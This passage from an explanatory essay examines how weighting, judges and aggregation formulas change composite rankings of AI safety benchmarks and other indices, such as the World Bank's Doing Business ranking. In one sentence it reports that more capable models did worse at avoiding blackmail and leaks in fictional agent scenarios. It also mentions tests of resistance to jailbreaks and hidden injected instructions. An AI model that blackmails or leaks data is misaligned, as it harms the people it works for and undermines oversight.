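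Ignoring correlations between errors had little effect on the intervals in the table, but it had a larger effect on the product of the scores of two agents working in sequence. That product was 0.827, with an interval from 0.787 to 0.867. Treating the agents' errors as independent gave an interval from 0.796 to 0.857, which is about 24 per cent too narrow. If a regulator required the whole interval to be above 0.79, the system would wrongly pass under the assumption of independence.

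The formula also matters more for a threshold than for a ranking. If the minimum score is 0.65, the random forest passes with the arithmetic and quadratic means and fails with the other two. Sokolov and colleagues intend their scores for compliance decisions, where whether each model passes may matter more than which one ranks higher.

Gordienko and colleagues tested how resampling affects majority rankings of models by accuracy, speed and answer length. Where the original results gave a consistent ranking, the winner still beat every other model in 87 per cent of the new samples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76 per cent.

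### Rankings that changed a lot

Some of the largest disagreements between rankings are among country indices. Stevens et al. (2023), in *Composite environmental indices*, reviewed ten indices of countries' environments. Two of these were the Environmental Performance Index and the ecological footprint, which compares people's demand on nature with its supply. With ranks rescaled to run from 0 to 100, their 2018 rankings of countries differed by an average of 45 places. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 33 places on average, and exact opposites by 50, so these two nearly reverse each other.

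Most of that difference probably comes from what the indices measure. Richer countries tend to score higher on the Environmental Performance Index, which includes some effects on human health, such as exposure to heavy metals. They also tend to consume more, which gives them larger footprints. Stevens et al. found that indices covering health or policy generally agree with one another, but are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with indices of the environment alone. Changing the weights can't show whether a measure of the environment should include clean drinking water.

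Changing the weights within one index can still alter its ranking a lot. Stevens et al. cite a 2022 study by Pinar, who found that alternative weights in the Environmental Performance Index would move 67 countries by at least 30 places and 37 of them by at least 50. The new limits that Kelemen and colleagues gave a single indicator moved countries by at most four places, so how much a ranking changes depends partly on how much the analyst changes the score.

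*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) recomputed the ranking of 11 teams in a competition for AI agents, varying the weight of planning against execution and the factor that scales another term, t-match. The average *τ* with the official ranking was only 0.61, so about 11 of the 55 pairs of teams reversed on average. The scaling factor mattered more than the weight, because t-match is almost irrelevant when the factor is small and dominates the total when it is large.

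*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores 158 AI benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room they leave for improvement, and how widely developers of capable models use them. Small changes to the parameters barely affect the ranking, but removing one of the three components moves benchmarks by 11 to 16 places on average, and by up to 82. Removing one of three components is a bigger change than removing one of FinTrace's nine metrics, and the three components are only weakly to moderately correlated, with every correlation below 0.5.

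Zhu and colleagues see these large shifts as a strength, because they suggest each component adds information. Cao and colleagues see the small shifts in FinTrace as a strength too, because they suggest the ranking is reliable. Both interpretations are reasonable, but a composite score can't have much of both strengths.

### Diversity and stability

The arithmetic behind this conflict is simple. The difference between two systems' weighted sums is

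*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

where each *d* is the difference between their results on one component. If one system is ahead on every component, all the *d*'s have the same sign and no positive weights can reverse the order. If each system is ahead on something, there are always weights that reverse it, though they may be as extreme as the 6.25 per cent for models A and B. Correlated components tend to give the *d*'s the same sign. Components that trade off against each other, such as speed and accuracy, give them different signs more often.

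Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how strong the conflict is in practice. Their measure of diversity is 0 if all of a benchmark's tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are as varied as random ones. For benchmarks that average scores, their measure of sensitivity comes from replacing some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. If a share *α* of the answers stays the same, a model's score on the task becomes

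*α* × original score + (1 − *α*) × score on random answers

The last term is the same for every model, so it can't affect the ranking. Adding noise therefore has the same effect as weighting the task by *α*, and doesn't change the order of models within the task. Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of weights that changes the overall ranking most.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
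| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

Across seven benchmarks of this kind, the more diverse ones were more sensitive. Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that reversed order and 0.77 with the largest move by any one model. A low share of reversed pairs can still hide a big change for one model, as happened on GLUE.

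These are worst cases, and the search allowed one task to have at least 100 times the weight of another, which few people would defend. But many people would consider weights that differ by up to a factor of two reasonable, and even within that limit, 13 per cent of the pairs in OpenLLM reversed and one of its 100 models moved about 45 places.

Zhang and Hardt also studied 11 benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat other models. The irrelevant change in this case was adding weaker models to the comparison. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was lower, at 0.61 when sensitivity was measured by reversed pairs and 0.50 when it was measured by the largest move. Still, in over half of the benchmarks, adding weaker models could move one of the leading models by at least half the length of the ranking.

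Changing the formula doesn't remove the problem. Stanford's HELM project, which also produced HELM Safety, first ranked models by average win rate because its tests used different metrics. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that HELM Capabilities switched to mean scores in 2025, partly because win rates depend on which other models are in the comparison. The same paper finds that the arithmetic mean is among the easiest rules to manipulate, since a developer can change the ranking by training for relatively few tasks.

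This is awkward for safety scores, because people usually combine safety tests to cover different risks. In current models, refusing harmful requests even tends to conflict with answering harmless ones. A score that includes both will probably be less stable than one that combines several refusal tests, but it will cover more of what people want from a safe model.

*EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for robots and other physical agents, recommends ranking systems under at least three sets of weights and flagging any reversals. This seems a sensible minimum, provided the weights reflect what different users want. FinTrace left out each metric in turn, but it would have been more informative to test a set of weights for users who mainly care about correct answers.

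### Prompts and judges

Most sensitivity analyses of weights start from finished test results. In safety benchmarks, those results already depend on which prompts the evaluator uses and how a judge, usually another language model, decides whether a response is unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies and scored 13 open models' responses to each set of prompts with each benchmark's scoring method.

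The scoring methods differ widely in strictness. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, JailbreakBench's method rated about 12 per cent of responses unsafe, while ForbiddenQuestions' own method rated 97 per cent unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left ForbiddenQuestions' method out when they compared rankings because it rated almost everything unsafe.

The remaining 20 combinations mostly agree about the best and worst models. Gemma-2 is always among the three safest, and two models modified to stop them refusing are always among the four least safe. The order in the middle is much less certain. One model adapted for finance moves across nine positions, and two other specialised models move across six. The rankings are therefore more reliable for a buyer who wants to rule out the worst models than for one choosing between two models in the middle.

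The wording of the judge's instructions has a similar effect. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 versions of the instructions. The average *τ* between rankings was 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models reversed. The safest model and the least safe model almost never changed places. On HarmBench's copyright items, which seem to measure a different trait from its other items, the share of responses rated harmful varied by about 40 percentage points with the wording.

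### Stability and validity

A stable ranking may not measure safety. Zhang and Hardt point out that copying a single task many times makes a perfectly stable benchmark. A safety score built from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a few similar tests would come close to repeating one task. The useless model that refuses everything would rank first, or tie for first, whatever the weights and whether the evaluator used the mean, the median or the lowest result.

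A shared judge can also make rankings agree. Khan and Hadfield-Menell reasoned that if benchmarks measure a harm such as privacy violations, two benchmarks' privacy rankings should agree more than one benchmark's privacy and fraud rankings. They found this pattern for only four of ten categories. Rankings from different benchmarks agreed fairly well for concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate.

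For the other categories, a model's rank may depend more on the benchmark than on the type of harm. Reweighting the categories within one benchmark could then leave the ranking almost unchanged, because the same prompt style and the same judge affect every category. An evaluator who tested only the weights would find the ranking very stable, even though another benchmark might rank the models differently.

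## Whether one number improves decisions about safety

A hospital that must pick one chatbot will weigh the test results against each other somehow, even if nobody publishes a total. If a committee reads 40 separate results and picks a favourite, its members may be unable to say what trade-offs they made. Probably the best argument for a composite score is that anyone can see the weights in the formula and object to them.

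A single number also makes it easier for people to agree. When the World Bank was reviewing its ranking of countries by ease of doing business, the Center for Global Development's *The Doing Business Rankings* (2013) argued for fixing the ranking instead of scrapping it. Policymakers have to win over other agencies, members of parliament and the media, and opponents can block almost anything with "a blizzard of detail".

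A single score can also make safety decisions worse. A committee can reject a chatbot as soon as it learns that the chatbot recommends lethal doses, but in a weighted average, good results on other tests can offset that failure. Developers have a reason to work on whatever raises the total most easily. People who see a "safety score" may also assume it covers more than was tested.

### Meaningful, useful and legitimate scores

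Roberts and colleagues say that statements about an index should be meaningful, useful and legitimate. Only meaningfulness has a precise definition, which is that a statement's truth doesn't depend on the choice of scale. A useful statement helps the person who has to make a particular decision. Legitimacy means that people collect and use the information in a way that respects the culture, organisations and laws involved.

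Body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, shows that whether a number is meaningful, useful or legitimate are separate questions. Saying that one person's index is higher than another's is meaningful, but it would be just as meaningful if the formula divided weight by the 500th power of height. Whether the index is useful depends on evidence. In one study, it identified only 44.3 per cent of the men who were obese by body fat, but it correctly classified 90.1 per cent of the others as not obese. It works less well for athletes, whose extra weight may be muscle. On the island of Nauru, where people traditionally associated fatness with fertility and beauty, a doctor who prescribed treatment because of the index might not be acting legitimately.

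A meaningless comparison can still be useful, as in Roberts and colleagues' example of mean pollution grades on an ordinal scale. The Future of Life Institute's averaged letter grades could be useful in the same way. We can learn almost nothing from the difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87, but probably something from the difference between a C+ and an F.

Researchers who study air-pollution indices also describe two ways an index can mislead. It can raise a false alarm, which they call ambiguity, or make dangerous air look safer than it is, which they call eclipsicity. Eclipsicity is usually the worse error for a safety score, and averaging one alarming result with many good ones can easily cause it.

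### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business project is a well-documented case of a single number influencing decisions. According to the World Bank, the project's reports grew from 133 economies in the first, in 2003, to 190 in the last, in 2019. In 2006 the Bank introduced an overall index, and governments took the resulting ranking seriously. Vladimir Putin wanted to move Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018, according to The Moscow Times' *'Doing Business' Report Could Be Ditched* (2013). In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) found in a survey experiment that the ranking affected how professional investors saw investment opportunities. They also describe how India's government agencies worked together to improve the country's position.

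A ranking can create pressure, but whether the pressure does any good depends on what raises the rank. Critics had warned for years that the World Bank's ease-of-doing-business ranking pushed countries to lower taxes and wages and weaken regulation, as Inter Press Service reported in 2013. That year an independent panel advised the Bank to drop the overall ranking and instead publish each country's scores in ten areas, such as starting a business and enforcing contracts, according to South China Morning Post's *Panel recommends World Bank ditch ease-of-doing-business rankings*.

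The Cato Institute's *Doing Business under Fire* conceded that nobody can weight the ten indicators objectively, but still called the proposal "a grave mistake", partly because governments trying to improve used the report as a focal point. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had already said that rankings were part of the report's success (World Bank, 2013), and the Bank kept them.

Four years later, staff changed data to protect China's rank. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers hired by the Bank, reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen people for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. China had ranked 78th in the previous edition but fell to 85th in the draft of the 2018 edition. Its own results had improved, but countries ranked close to it had improved more. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about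 the country's rank, and the Bank was negotiating with China and its other members for more capital.

Aides to the president asked for a simulation that added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have put China 70th. Managers also considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of a weighted average, but the same rule would have raised other countries too. In the end, the team looked for data points that somebody could reasonably question, and changed three of them. China's score rose by nearly a point, which moved the country up seven places, back to 78th.

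The lawyers concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, was directly involved. She disagrees "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (Fox Business, *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*). The lawyers also found that staff had altered Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition to move it above Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. The World Bank (2021) ended Doing Business the day after the lawyers submitted their report.

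A sensitivity analysis might include using the better of two cities. The problem was that people compared the alternatives by the rank each would give China. If only ten separate scores had been published, people could still have changed the data, but they would have had less to gain from three small changes, because the complaints were about the overall rank. If a government used a safety score to decide which models it could buy, developers would have a similar reason to pressure the score's publisher.

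The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, scores ten topics and gives no overall ranking. Asia Times reports criticism that this format is more fragmented and harder to interpret. Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version* still expresses a wish for "a final score with a winner", and its headline calls the results rankings.

### What safety benchmarks leave out

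A composite score can't contain information that its component tests didn't collect. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79 per cent) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, which count a rude answer and instructions for a weapon as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those come with a principled reason for the boundaries between levels.

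The review also sorted the 210 benchmarks by the kind of risk they test for. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) test only risks that their designers had defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new forms of risks that people already expect, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A high average over many such benchmarks therefore mostly shows that a model copes with problems people had already thought of. Only 72 of the benchmarks come with a statement of which risks they don't cover.

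A failure rate is also a poor guide to harm unless it is combined with how often people make harmful requests. Suppose two chatbots each comply with 2 per cent of harmful requests. If one gets a harmful request in every 1,000 conversations and the other in every 10,000, the first gives 20 harmful answers per million conversations and the second gives 2. Yu and colleagues also estimate that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ by a factor of ten in the risk they pose in use.

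Sometimes a headline number rewards a system that can't do the task at all. R-Judge is a benchmark that asks models to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of unsafe records that the model catches, and the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated what a program would get if it called everything unsafe. It would catch all the unsafe records, and 52.7 per cent of its labels would be correct, since that is the share of unsafe records in the benchmark. So its F1 would be

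2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The program would score only 0.5 if the measure were the mean of accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe ones.

### Safetywashing

Safetywashing, or passing off a more capable model as a safer one, works only if more capable models score higher on safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how many benchmarks show this correlation.

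They gave each chat model a capability score, using the weighted combination of results on 12 capability benchmarks that captured the most variation between models, about 71 per cent. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the results on each safety benchmark, with all safety results arranged so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
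| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people have written | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
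| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Averaging ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench would produce something close to another capability score. Averaging TruthfulQA with WMDP could give the same result even as models became both more truthful and more dangerous, because capability raises one score and lowers the other.

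One of the clearest cases is itself a sum. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a model's stated confidence and what happens, so lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, a simple version is

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first term measures calibration, and the second gets smaller as accuracy rises above a half. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time but always says it is 70 per cent sure. Its score is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Another is right 60 per cent of the time and always says it is 60 per cent sure. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, which is worse. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a metric based on the calibration term alone.

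Whether it matters that a safety score correlates with capability depends on who is using the score. A hospital that wants a chatbot to get facts right needn't care whether the accuracy comes from safety research or from a larger model. The correlation matters to someone who wants to credit a developer for safety work or decide which research to fund. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate on problems that won't go away as models improve.

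Later studies have mostly found weaker or less consistent links. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how prone AI agents are to dangerous behaviour and found little connection between this and the models' ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was near the top of those ratings but among the worst in the safety test.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages. Attacks tended to succeed less often where a model was more accurate on general knowledge questions, with a correlation of −0.47. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average. This suggests that a model with unusually good knowledge in one language isn't unusually safe in that language. It doesn't refute the finding of Ren and colleagues, because they measured overall differences between models, which the adjustment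 removes.

Wang and colleagues compared a capability score with models' behaviour in two safety tests. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44), but capability was almost unrelated to resisting jailbreaks (0.08). Among about 40 models, the correlations were −0.16 and 0.34, though the uncertainty is too large to be sure that either really changed. The correlation also depended on the metric used within a single benchmark, R-Judge. The mean of the accuracies on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, while the correlation for accuracy on safe records alone was 0.16. It seems best, then, to report each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, and to check it again as models change.

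### Rankings, purchases, releases and the law

A public ranking needs attention, and a single number attracts it more easily. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey behind the institute's index was already affecting companies' internal discussions. Companies showed little or no interest in the survey at first, but five of the nine completed it.

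Filling in a survey is weak evidence of safer conduct, though. The index's reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems reached certain danger thresholds. Companies ranked lower may have had fewer commitments to drop, but a reader who saw only the ranking wouldn't learn about these changes. Mistral, which got a failing grade, objects that the index penalises open models even though the businesses that use them can add their own safety controls. In Roberts and colleagues' terms, this is partly a complaint about legitimacy.

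A buyer needs to know something narrower, and the total may measure something else. Wang and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three agent benchmarks, and the table shows three of the models. The last column is the plain mean of the other three columns.

| Model | Recognises safe records (R-Judge) | Resists instructions hidden in its inputs (InjecAgent) | Doesn't complete harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Mean |
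| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The small Llama model had the best AgentHarm result of all 18 models. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model may have been too weak to finish. A company that wants an agent to read emails from strangers should care most about hidden instructions, and GPT-4.1-nano came first on that test. If the company chose by the mean, it would pick o3-mini instead. For a buyer with no special concern, o3-mini looks like a sensible choice because it has the highest mean and does fairly well on everything. A composite score can help a buyer make a shortlist, provided the buyer then looks at the separate results.

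A model can be safer than every rival and still be too dangerous to release, so a developer making that decision doesn't need a ranking. Separate limits for each dangerous capability, like OpenAI's, suit the decision better, but they can miss risks that add up. A model just below the limit in five categories may be more dangerous overall than one just above it in a single category. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to set criteria for each systemic risk they identify and to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable.

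Once a law attaches penalties to a score, developers gain most from small improvements near the pass mark, even if these do little for safety. The choice of weights also becomes political. Roberts and colleagues quote the World Health Organization's air-quality guidelines, which leave each country to set its own legal standards because countries balance health risks against feasibility and cost differently. A regulator that wrote a composite safety score into law would make a similar trade-off, and a company that failed by a fraction of a point could fairly ask who chose the weights and on what authority.
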